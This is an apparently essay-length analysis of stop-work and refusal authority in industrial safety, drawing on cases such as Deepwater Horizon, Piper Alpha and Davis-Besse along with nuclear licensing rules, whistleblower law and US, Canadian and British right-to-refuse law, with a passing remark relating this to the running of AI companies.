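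Xcel Energy, which owned the plant, had a written stop-work policy. According to the United Steelworkers' summary of the CSB's findings, an addendum to the contract let Xcel's employees order RPI to stop if they saw unsafe practices in the penstock. It did not give the same power to RPI's crew, who were closest to the hazard. The painters might not have used it, since they may not have realized how dangerous the solvent was in an enclosed space.

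The Department of Energy's worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851, applies to contractors on the department's sites and to their subcontractors at every level, so a painter three contracts removed from the department has the same stop-work authority as an employee of the main contractor. Contractors who share a workplace must coordinate so that everyone's role is clear. However, workers may stop work only in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and according to approved procedures, which could make a nervous worker hesitate. Site procedures can be more encouraging. SLAC's procedure covers every worker at its facilities and gives a stop precedence over all other priorities and procedures.

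Even when contractors have the authority to stop work, an employer can rely on it too much. At the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in February 1999, workers were replacing pipe on a tall processing tower while the unit was still running. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, spilled from the pipe onto hot equipment and ignited, killing four workers and seriously injuring a fifth. Tosco's management said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it.

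The CSB did not accept this as an adequate safeguard and concluded that planning the job properly prevents accidents more effectively than stop-work authority. The pressure to finish a job has usually grown by the time someone needs to stop it. A worker may also have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions, and contractors and hired equipment cost money while they stand idle. All three pressures apply on almost any building site. Tosco's managers could have shut down the unit before the job began, when no worker would have had to confront anyone.

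### Deepwater Horizon: authority without recognition

In 2010 both BP, which operated the Macondo well, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, had programmes that let any employee stop work. On 20 April the crew were preparing to seal the well temporarily and leave it for another rig. They were about to replace heavy drilling mud, whose weight helped hold back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. First they had to check that the cement at the bottom of the well would hold without the mud's weight.

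To do this, they ran a negative pressure test. The crew reduces the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays at zero. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably getting in.

The presidential commission on the spill reported in 2011 that the crew bled the pressure off the drill pipe more than once, but it came back each time, eventually reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. Donald Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, insisted on a second test using the kill line, another pipe whose reading should have matched because it led into the same well. Nothing flowed from the kill line, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400. The crew explained the difference by a "bladder effect", an idea that the commission attributed to an experienced Transocean employee and that experts later rejected. The crew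 accepted the test as a success at about 8 p.m., and the well blew out less than two hours later.

The people who knew about the conflicting readings therefore included BP's supervisors and senior members of Transocean's drilling crew, any of whom could have stopped the job. About an hour after accepting the test, Vidrine discussed it by telephone with a BP engineer in Houston, who didn't stop the job either. Most of the 126 people aboard had the same authority but probably knew, at most, that the well had passed the test, so a cook or a crane operator had no reason to intervene.

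More authority probably would not have helped any of these people, because the group that had the information misread it and everyone else lacked it. The commission found that neither government regulations nor written industry protocols included a standard procedure for running the test or interpreting the result. If a rule had defined any unexplained pressure as a failure, nobody would have had to win the argument about the bladder effect for the test to count as failed.

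Money and time may also have played a part. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and a failed test would have meant more delay. But Vidrine insisted on a second test, which suggests that he had doubts and was willing to spend time on them. Much as at Morton Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch, he and the others lacked a reason to treat the remaining doubt as sufficient grounds to stop, and in this case they talked themselves out of their doubt.

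The CSB similarly concluded that workers who don't clearly understand the risks are less likely to notice when a major barrier has failed, and so less likely to stop the job. It proposed involving workers in planning, risk analysis and incident investigations, in a passage quoted by ISHN's *Deepwater Horizon*, an article in a safety trade publication. This would help with dangers nobody can see, since a worker who took part in the planning would know which test result should stop the job.

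The same failure occurred on land in January 2018, when a gas well in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma, blew out about three and a half hours after workers had removed the drill pipe. The fire killed five people in the driller's cabin. The drilling mud hadn't kept gas out of the well. The company had a written stop-work policy, but nobody had a reason to use it because nobody detected the gas in time to close the well. The CSB called such programmes an important last resort that is prone to fail against broader process hazards.

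Too much information can make stop-work authority as hard to use as too little. In September 2022, during an abnormal situation at the BP-Husky refinery in Oregon, Ohio, someone deliberately released naphtha from a pressurized vessel to the ground. The vapour ignited and killed two employees, and the company put the damage at $597 million. CSB's *Status Change Summary ORC (BP Husky R3)* describes a recommendation for detailed procedures and regular training on how employees would use their stop-work authority, with emphasis on abnormal situations such as alarm floods, when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. Operators in an alarm flood may have no time to work out what to stop. Practice and clear conditions for shutting down would probably help them more than another reminder that anyone can stop work.

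### Piper Alpha: recognition without a decision

At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion hit Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline system and kept doing so after the first explosion. The pressure pushed oil back to Piper Alpha, where it fed the fire. Claymore, about 22 miles away, kept producing for roughly an hour.

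Many accounts say that the managers of the other platforms kept producing because they had no permission from shore to shut down. Claymore's manager tried to consult his company's office in Aberdeen, and one of his senior staff urged him to stop production while he waited. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry and reported in 1990, concluded that the managers had been reluctant to take responsibility for shutting down oil production and were badly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. That criticism makes sense only if the decision was theirs to make. Whatever their formal powers were, they seem to have behaved as though they needed approval.

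Unlike the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, the managers of the platforms connected to Piper Alpha knew that something terrible was happening. They may not have understood that their own oil was feeding the fire, and they may have expected Piper's crew to get it under control. But knowing that the next platform on the pipeline had exploded was already a good reason to stop pumping. The main obstacle was the risk of stopping unnecessarily. Restarting a platform can take days, so a mistaken shutdown would have been expensive, and the manager who ordered it would have been responsible. Everyone expected him to keep pumping until someone told him to stop.

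The American rule on ultimate work authority would address part of this, because a manager who holds that authority may act on personal judgement in an emergency without calling the office. But the rule requires one person to be in charge of several facilities only when they are attached and working together, or close to one another, to carry out an operation. Platforms many miles apart on a shared pipeline probably don't qualify, so each manager could still wait for the other, or for staff onshore, to act.

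A general power to stop would have been less useful to Claymore's manager than a standing instruction to stop sending oil if a connected platform reported an explosion, and to telephone Aberdeen afterwards. Under that instruction, he would have needed permission to keep producing.

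## Nuclear plants: the operator's duty to shut down and the independence of quality staff

The licence of a US nuclear plant lists conditions in which the reactor has to stop, and when one of them arises, the staff would need permission to keep it running. The manager of the Claymore platform had no such standing instruction on the night Piper Alpha exploded. A nuclear plant has three safeguards. Equipment shuts the reactor down automatically when a measurement passes a limit, licensed operators can shut it down by hand, and quality-assurance staff, who check parts, repairs and procedures, can hold up work that doesn't meet requirements. These safeguards can fail together. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel that all three had failed to detect. That is a caution for people who want AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

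### Automatic shutdown

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurized-water reactor, the commonest type in the United States, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the rods above the core. An automatic shutdown, also called a trip or scram, works like this:

1. Instruments continuously measure the neutron level and the pressure, temperature and flow of the cooling water, usually with three or four separate instruments for each important quantity.
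2. If two of them pass a preset limit, breakers open and cut the power to the mechanisms.
3. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

Losing electrical power also drops the control rods, so a blackout stops the reactor without anyone having to recognize the danger or defend the decision to a manager.

Requiring at least two instruments to signal danger before a shutdown can reduce both false stops and missed stops. As an invented example, suppose a plant has four instruments, each with a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger, and that their faults are independent. A false stop would require at least two false alarms at once, a probability of about 6 in 10,000. A missed stop would require at least three instruments to miss the danger, a probability of about 4 in a million. With a single instrument, both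 probabilities would be 1 in 100.

The calculation fails if one fault can disable everything at once. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers stayed closed after a genuine signal to shut down. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. An operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted with the fault uncorrected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, responded by requiring plants to review unplanned shutdowns systematically before restarting.

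A scram also doesn't remove all the danger. At first, the radioactive material in the core still produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat, and pumps must carry it away. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

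Who may restart a reactor depends on how serious the event was. After an ordinary trip, the company reviews the cause and decides for itself whether to restart. If the reactor has exceeded a safety limit, one of the boundaries that protect the fuel and the cooling system, federal rules are stricter: "Operation must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission."

### The operator's authority to shut down

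The operator's duty to shut down comes partly from the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence. When the plant fails to meet one of these limits, under federal rules "the licensee shall shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted." If one of two emergency pumps breaks, for example, the specifications might give the plant 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operators have to begin shutting down, even if the other pump works and nobody can show that an accident is likely.

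Operators also have a more general authority to shut down, because no list of limits covers everything. A 1976 industry standard, ANSI N18.7, which the NRC endorsed, makes the reactor operator responsible for shutting down the reactor if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy, or if a reading passes a trip limit and the automatic system doesn't respond, as at Salem. Crews are trained to act on less than the words "in jeopardy" suggest, by taking the cautious course when they don't understand what the reactor is doing. An operator who scrams the reactor because two readings conflict is following that training. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon also had two conflicting readings, but they looked for an explanation that let them carry on.

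Not everyone at the plant has this authority. The NRC allows only licensed operators and senior operators to handle the controls. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, which normally includes handling faults in a simulator. Once licensed, they keep training and take an operating test every year. According to the eCFR, licence holders at power reactors must take part in drug and alcohol testing, and a licence expires after six years.

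The training helps operators recognize a dangerous condition, and the simulator lets them practise shutting down where a false stop has no consequences. Operators also have a reason to resist pressure, because each licence belongs to the individual and the NRC can take it away. The licensing rules in the eCFR apply to anyone the plant designates to direct an operator's licensed work, so a vice president without a licence shouldn't tell an operator how to run the reactor.

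Managers can still put pressure on the control room. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about its Watts Bar plant, where operators feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though they had the same licences and legal authority as operators at any other plant. One reason for this fear was a perception that people outside the control room were unduly influencing operating decisions.

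The way regulators measure performance can also discourage shutdowns. The NRC counts each reactor's unplanned scrams, including manual ones, and a plant with more than three per 7,000 hours of operation can expect extra inspection. The count is useful because a high number may well be a sign of poor maintenance. But the industry worried early on that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate, and operators shouldn't have to think about the plant's annual statistics when deciding whether to stop a reactor.

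### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Technical specifications can't anticipate every accident, and in a bad enough emergency, following them might make things worse. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification" when three conditions hold:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
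3. No action that complies with the licence and would protect people equally well is immediately apparent.

The next paragraph, 50.54(y), requires a licensed senior operator to approve the action before anyone takes it. The NRC explains that this is the lowest rank that can approve it. A more senior person may also have the authority, but the senior operator on shift doesn't have to find one.

Operators don't need 50.54(x) to shut down a reactor, because they can normally scram it without breaking any rule. They might need it to bypass a safety system that was making an accident worse, or to use equipment in a way the licence prohibits. An unnecessary scram loses electricity and puts some strain on the plant, but wrongly bypassing a safety system may remove the protection the plant needs most.

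It makes sense to tie the decision to shut down to a licensed role. Someone who sees one broken pump may not know that another system depends on it, while the senior operator is responsible for the condition of the whole plant. Two people acting separately could also undo each other's work. The operators at Three Mile Island had licences and still misunderstood what was happening, so training doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but an untrained person is unlikely to have done better.

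The case for restricting the authority to halt a task is much weaker, and any mechanic can put down a tool and ask for advice. The disadvantage of restricting authority over the reactor is that the licensed person may lack the relevant information. An engineer may know about a crack that no control-room instrument detects, and the operator can then act on it only if the engineer speaks up.

The NRC is now loosening the link between these decisions and the traditional licence. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for new commercial reactors (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The emergency rule in Part 53 lets a departure be approved by a senior operator or by a "generally licensed reactor operator", a category for certain reactors whose safety depends less on staff actions (eCFR). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports a further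 proposal in September for more flexible licensing of control-room staff at existing and new plants. Simpler reactors may not need such highly trained operators. But if a plant relies on its operators to resist commercial pressure, a less demanding licence could also give them less standing to do so.

### Quality staff and the schedule

An operator can shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, but can't tell from the control room whether a welder used the right metal. Quality-assurance staff are supposed to catch such faults earlier. They inspect work that affects safety, audit the people who do it, and check that repairs have fixed the problem.

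According to CustomsMobile, Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires that quality staff have enough authority and freedom within the company to find faults, propose or arrange a remedy, and check that someone has carried it out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

The rule addresses a conflict of interest. If an inspector works for the manager who has to finish a repair on time, failing the repair makes the person who writes the inspector's appraisal look bad. An inspector who reports through a separate chain of command has less to fear. But the separation is only partial, because the same company employs both the inspector and the manager and loses money when the plant is idle. At Hanford, by contrast, a dispute over a stop can go to a union representative whom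 the employer doesn't control.

Criterion I doesn't mention stopping work, and an inspector who can only identify problems and recommend solutions is closer to an adviser. EFCOG, a group of Department of Energy contractors, reproduces another quality standard in a comparison of requirements. That standard goes further, requiring that quality staff be able to assure that further processing, delivery, installation or use is "controlled" until someone has properly dealt with a defect. In practice, an inspector might attach a hold tag to a faulty valve, and nobody could install it until the company had repaired it, replaced it or justified using it as it was. This power to block a piece of work is much like the hold points elsewhere in Appendix B, but it seldom extends to a running reactor. An inspector who finds a defect in an operating plant would normally report it, and the operators would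 then decide whether the technical specifications require a shutdown.

These rules may soon change for some plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an alternative to Appendix B called Appendix T. Appendix B has been in force since 1970, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) notes concerns about how it fits modern practice. Power Magazine reports that applicants who met certain conditions could choose Appendix T, and that its requirements would be stricter for the parts of a plant that matter more to safety. This is sensible if it gives inspectors more time for those parts. Appendix T would also remove NRC oversight of suppliers and vendors where appropriate, which would make the independence of the companies' own inspectors more important.

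### Protection for people who raise concerns

A nuclear worker who reports a problem has two kinds of legal protection. The first is an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, which prohibits plants and their contractors from discriminating against employees for protected activities (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). These include giving the NRC or the employer information about alleged violations. Discrimination includes dismissal and other changes to pay or conditions of employment. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, but a fine doesn't give the worker their job back.

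A worker punished for a protected activity, such as raising a safety concern, can seek a remedy under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The worker must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the punishment and show that the protected activity contributed to it. The employer then loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. The department can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. If it takes more than a year to decide, the worker can go to federal court.

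Section 211 covers a worker who thinks a faulty valve could endanger the surrounding towns, even if it endangers no one inside the plant, whereas ordinary refusal law generally concerns danger to workers. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that nuclear law prohibits, provided the employee has told the employer what is illegal about it. The section doesn't expressly mention halting other people's work. An operator who scrams a reactor and reports the reason would probably have a good case, but would have to make it under a law written mainly for people who report violations.

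Congress added the protection in 1978, as section 210, because its members felt strongly about it, according to the NRC. For years it was unclear whether the law protected a worwho had complained only to the employer. This uncertainty hurt quality inspectors most, because their job is to report problems internally. In 1984 one federal appeals court protected an inspector who had complained inside his company, and another refused to protect one who had done the same. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* describes a 1986 letter to Duke Power, in which the agency insisted that internal reports of quality and safety problems are protected even if the employee never contacts the NRC. In 1992 Congress settled the question by protecting workers who complain internally.

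Workers with good cases can still lose. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained in 1984 about radioactive contamination that colleagues had left on work tables, and lost her job. An administrative judge found that the company had broken the law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her claim because she had missed the filing deadline, which was then only 30 days.

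Most complaints of retaliation end in dismissal, withdrawal or a settlement, so a low number of proven cases doesn't necessarily mean that retaliation is rare. The NRC offers mediation before it investigates. If the worker and the company settle, the NRC checks that the agreement doesn't stop the worker from raising safety concerns, and normally closes the case without deciding whether anyone retaliated. A settlement compensates the worker sooner, but neither the public nor colleagues who are wondering whether to speak up learn who was right.

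The NRC also tries to prevent retaliation through its 1996 policy on a "safety conscious work environment". In such a workplace, employees feel free to raise safety concerns, and managers review them promptly, give them proper priority and tell the person who raised them what they decided. The policy is not enforceable, but the NRC can order a company to pursue the policy's aims. Later in 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation for years, the agency ordered the owner to bring in an independent organization to oversee how it handled their concerns. Millstone's reactors were already shut down, so the owner had a strong incentive to satisfy the NRC before asking to restart them.

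### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have similar cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting.

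Davis-Besse, near Toledo, was among them. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year but never issued it. Instead they accepted a compromise in which FirstEnergy would shut down on 16 February and take some precautions until then, such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

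In March, workers who were repairing a cracked nozzle found that it moved. Boric acid in the cooling water leaking through the crack had eaten a roughly football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. NRC researchers later estimated that the lining could have burst after as little as two more months of operation.

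The automatic system could not have stopped the plant in time, because it had no instrument to measure the thickness of the steel. It would have shut the reactor down if the lining had burst and the pressure had fallen.

The operators at Davis-Besse had the authority and, strictly speaking, the duty to shut the reactor down. The technical specifications allowed no leakage through the wall of the cooling system and required operators to begin shutting down within hours if there was any. But they also allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and the plant's measured leakage stayed well below that. Because the duty to shut down depended on someone finding out where the water came from, the operators could treat it as acceptable leakage from an unknown source, when part of it was a prohibited leak from the reactor vessel.

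Engineers and managers had the best clues. Boric acid had collected on top of the vessel for years, and in 2000 the deposits were red with rust. Rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and staff repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. The structure around the top of the vessel made inspection difficult, but managers had put off a 1990 proposal to cut larger openings in it. During the refuelling in 2000, workers failed to remove all the deposits before the plant restarted.

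The quality staff could have objected to that restart, but in their audit they praised the engineers for cleaning thoroughly. Their independence from the schedule didn't help because they had accepted the same mistaken account as everyone else, so they had no dispute with anyone about the schedule. FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that the regulations required.

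The NRC was the last body that could have stopped Davis-Besse. In 1987 it had ordered another plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty. At Davis-Besse it didn't know about the hole, and FirstEnergy had misled it about how well earlier inspections had covered the vessel. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees.

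But the NRC knew enough to draft the order. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the delay. He also found that the agency seemed to have adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's judgement that the plant could run safely until February. The inspector general had the better argument, because the inspection was meant to find out whether the nozzles were sound, and it made little sense to require proof of a defect first. NASA's managers had similarly expected engineers at Morton Thiokol to prove the danger the night before the Challenger launch.

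The hole had taken years to form, so shutting down on 31 December, six and a half weeks earlier, would probably have revealed almost the same damage. The more serious failures came before then, when staff could have cleaned and inspected the vessel during a refuelling, without a special shutdown. Even so, the NRC allowed the plant to run for those six and a half weeks without knowing how close it was to an accident.

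An outside regulator also needs staff who can recognize a weak justification for delay. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC is losing staff faster than normal, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

In February 2003, during Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown, the NRC ordered every plant with a pressurized-water reactor to inspect the top of the reactor vessel at set intervals. To postpone an inspection, a plant had to request and justify an exception, and the NRC no longer needed evidence of a crack to require an inspection.

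## The legal right to refuse dangerous work

Few American workers can rely on a reactor operator's licence or a strong union contract when a task looks dangerous. Most get their right to refuse from one paragraph of a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), which applies only in emergencies and covers only their own task. Labour law also protects them if they refuse as a group. Safety representatives in Norway and Sweden can go further and halt other people's work until the danger is gone or a public authority has ruled on it.

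### The American rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 doesn't mention a right to refuse work. Section 11(c) prohibits employers from punishing employees for exercising their rights under the Act, and in 1973 the Labor Department issued a regulation that counts refusing a task among those rights in extreme circumstances. The starting point in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019) is discouraging. Employees generally have no right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions, because they can complain to the employer or request a government inspection. An employer may ordinarily discipline anyone who refuses to work. The exception has six conditions, and the employee must meet all of them:

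1. The employee has to choose between refusing the task and risking death or serious injury from a hazard at the workplace.
2. The employee refuses in good faith.
3. A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that the danger was real.
4. The employee has no reasonable alternative.
5. The situation is too urgent for the normal enforcement channels, such as an inspection.
6. Where possible, the employee has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

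The rule protects workers who make a reasonable mistake about danger. If a worker refuses to climb a scaffold that looks about to collapse, and an engineer later finds it sound, the worker can still win the case, provided that any sensible person would have been afraid. The rule doesn't protect a worker whose fear is honest but unreasonable, or one who uses a real danger as a pretext.

The fifth condition excludes most slow hazards. If a solvent may cause cancer after twenty years of exposure, an inspector has plenty of time to visit, so a worker who refuses to use it in the meantime has little protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that enforces the Act, reads this condition a little more generously, so that a refusal can also qualify if an inspection has already taken place. But OSHA expects employees to accept a safe and reasonable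 alternative assignment if the employer offers one.

The regulation has no procedure for what follows a refusal. The employer doesn't have to investigate, and the foreman may send someone else up the scaffold. Union contracts often fill these gaps, but OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* warns that the agency can't enforce those contracts. A worker at the Delaware City refinery who relied on the broader terms of the union agreement would have to use the union's grievance procedure.

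### Whirlpool v. Marshall

On 28 June 1974, a maintenance worker at Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, fell through a wire-mesh screen and died. The screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that dropped from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers climbed onto it to remove the fallen parts. Several workers had already fallen partly through, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. Whirlpool had begun to install stronger mesh but hadn't yet replaced the section that gave way.

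The company then banned its workers from stepping on the screen or its frame, and told them to stand on a raised platform and pull the parts out with hooks. Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, two of the maintenance workers, still thought the screen was unsafe. They pointed out dangerous areas to their foreman on 7 July, and two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to contact OSHA. He gave them the details but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. Deemer called OSHA the same day.

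On the next night shift, the foreman walked on part of the frame and ordered the two men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order apparently broke the company's ban. The men refused, and the company made them clock out without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift. It later put written reprimands in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued on their behalf. The trial judge found that the men had genuinely feared for their lives, that the danger was real and that they had no reasonable alternative. He still ruled against them because he thought the Labor Department had no power to create a right that Congress had left out of the Act. An appeals court disagreed, and in February 1980 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

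Whirlpool's case rested on two proposals Congress had dropped in 1970. One, which opponents called "strike with pay", would have let workers stay away from toxic substances without losing wages. The other would have let Labor Department officials temporarily shut down a dangerous plant. Whirlpool argued that Congress could hardly have meant to give ordinary workers a power it had refused to give expert inspectors.

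Justice Potter Stewart answered that the first proposal had nothing to do with emergencies, since workers could have used it only after an official finding and a 60-day wait. Congress had mainly objected to the pay. It had objected to the second proposal because officials could have closed a business without a judge's approval, but a worker who refuses a task does not close the business. The regulation gives employees no power to make the employer fix the hazard or "to clear the dangerous workplace of others".

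Stewart justified upholding the regulation by stressing how little it lets workers do. Deemer and Cornwell could refuse to step onto the screen, but they had no right to stop the next shift from using it. They also took a considerable risk, because an employer may punish a worker whose refusal a court later finds unreasonable or in bad faith. They had to decide late one evening, without knowing how a court would rule years later.

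The case also casts doubt on the assumption that workers can usually wait for the authorities. OSHA cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. Whirlpool contested the citation, and the commission that hears such disputes took nearly five years to uphold it. The commission then gave the company another six months to fix the problem, and the company appealed again.

The Court left the question of pay partly open. It read the regulation as imposing no general duty to pay workers for the time they refuse to work, but in a footnote it left the lower courts to decide whether docking these two men six hours' wages was discrimination. An employer discriminates when it treats an employee less favourably than others in a similar position, so a company that paid everyone else who was idle that night, but not those who had refused, might still break the law. *Labor and the Supreme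 Court* (1981), a review on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' website, went further than the opinion and concluded that employers don't have to pay for this time. The Court's position is little comfort to a worker who can't afford to lose a shift. The Delaware City agreement is much better on this point because it guarantees pay during a refusal.

### Refusing as a group

Workers who refuse together have a separate protection under the National Labor Relations Act, which covers "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection. The conditions they object to don't have to be deadly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962) concerned a machine shop in Baltimore that was too cold.

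On 5 January 1959, the temperature outside started at 11 degrees Fahrenheit, and the shop's main furnace had broken down overnight. The foreman saw his machinists huddling together and said that if they had any guts they would go home. One of them repeated this to the others, and seven of the eight left. The company's president fired all seven within about an hour and a half for breaking a rule against leaving without permission.

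The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ordered the company to take the men back and pay their lost wages. The company objected that they had made no specific demand before leaving and that it was already repairing the furnace. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The men had no union to speak for them and had complained about the cold before, so walking out was the most direct way to make their point. The repairs might have made the walkout unwise, but the Court held that a labour dispute existed whether or not the decision to leave was reasonable. The Court also held that a company rule couldn't take away the men's legal rights.

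This protection therefore covers more reasons for refusing work than OSHA's does, but it requires a group. Two machinists who leave together because they are cold have a strong case, but one who leaves purely on his own account probably doesn't. The Act also excludes supervisors and doesn't protect a walkout that breaks a contract. The contract rule is a serious limit for union members because, unlike the Baltimore machinists, they often work under contracts that prohibit strikes.

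Under section 502 (*29 U.S.C. § 143*), which Congress enacted in 1947, employees who quit work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work" are not on strike, so a no-strike clause doesn't apply to them. *Labor Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes an early case in which metal polishers walked out after a blower failed to clear the dust and cool the room. Their contract prohibited strikes, but the National Labor Relations Board held that section 502 protected them and that the employer should have let them return once it had repaired the blower.

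The U.S. Supreme Court made section 502 harder to use in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers of America* (1974). A ventilation structure in a coal mine had collapsed and sharply reduced the flow of air, and foremen had falsified records to hide it. The company suspended the foremen, then brought them back while criminal charges were pending. The miners struck because they didn't want to depend on these men for their safety.

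The miners lost. Their contract required them to take disputes to an arbitrator, and the U.S. Supreme Court read that as a promise not to strike. It also held that the safety issue was gone, because a court had suspended the foremen until the arbitrator decided. According to *United States Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers*, a lower-court decision from the same year, the Supreme Court requires a union that relies on section 502 to present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormal danger, not just an honest fear. The miners had a sensible reason to distrust the foremen, but distrust is hard to support with objective evidence such as an instrument reading.

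Evidence is even harder to gather for a danger that acts slowly, as workers at the TNS factory in Jonesboro, Tennessee, discovered. The factory made armour-piercing projectiles from depleted uranium, a radioactive metal that can cause cancer if people breathe in its dust over a long period. A joint safety committee of managers and workers had reported problems with dust levels and safety equipment. The workers walked out on 1 May 1981, when their contract expired. The company hired permanent replacements in July and refused to take the workers back when they offered to return the following February.

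The Sixth Circuit's *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B* (2002), a federal appeals court's decision, describes what followed:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board |
| 1987 | An administrative judge found that the company had broken the law |
| 1992 | The Board reversed the judge's decision, but its members couldn't agree on why |
| 1995 | Another appeals court told the Board to settle on a legal standard |
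| 1999 | The Board ruled for the workers and ordered reinstatement and back pay |
| 2002 | The Sixth Circuit cancelled the Board's order |

The Board's 1999 standard let workers rely on section 502 for dangers that build up slowly, as long as they had objective evidence and the threat was immediate. The Sixth Circuit accepted that interpretation. It also accepted that an employer may permanently replace ordinary strikers but not people who stop work under section 502. The court agreed that the workers had honestly feared the dust, but it found too little objective evidence to support their fear, and it refused to hold the company responsible for damages after the Board had taken so long. Twenty-one years after walking out, the workers received nothing from the order.

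### Other national rules

Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, sets an international standard for refusal by individual workers. The United States has not ratified it. Canada and the United Kingdom have their own refusal laws. Most Canadian employees come under provincial laws, but the table gives the federal code, which covers industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications.

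| Law | Grounds | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 155, Articles 13 and 19 | Reasonable justification to believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to the worker's own life or health | No "undue consequences", and no order to return while the danger continues |
| Canada Labour Code, sections 128 to 133 | Reasonable cause to believe that a task or workplace is dangerous to the employee or, in some cases, to another employee, unless the danger is a normal part of the job | No reprisals; in a dispute, the employer must prove that it did not punish the refusal |
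| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, sections 44 and 100 | Reasonable belief in a serious and imminent danger | Compensation for unfair treatment, and any dismissal for this reason is automatically unfair |

The Canadian code is the most useful of the three because it also sets out a procedure. The employer investigates the refusal, and then the workplace safety committee does. If the dispute continues, a government official investigates and decides. While the official investigates, the employer may give the job to someone else only if that person is qualified and knows why the first employee refused, and the employer has reasonable grounds to think the replacement won't be in danger. Employees left idle by the stoppage are normally paid until work resumes or the shift ends.

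In Canada, the burden of proof is on the employer when an employee complains of being punished for a refusal. In the United States, the employee has to persuade OSHA that the employer acted because of the refusal, which is hard because employers rarely write down such a motive.

British law doesn't reverse the burden of proof in the same way, but it covers workers who take "appropriate steps" to protect themselves or other people from a serious and imminent danger, as well as those who leave. That could include a worker who switches off a machine that somebody else is using. Courts still look closely at where the danger was. In 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled against a laser operator in Leeds who had stayed away from work early in the pandemic. The tribunal had found that he was afraid of the virus in general and had no reasonable belief in a serious and imminent danger at his spacious, thinly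 staffed workplace.

### Safety representatives in Norway and Sweden

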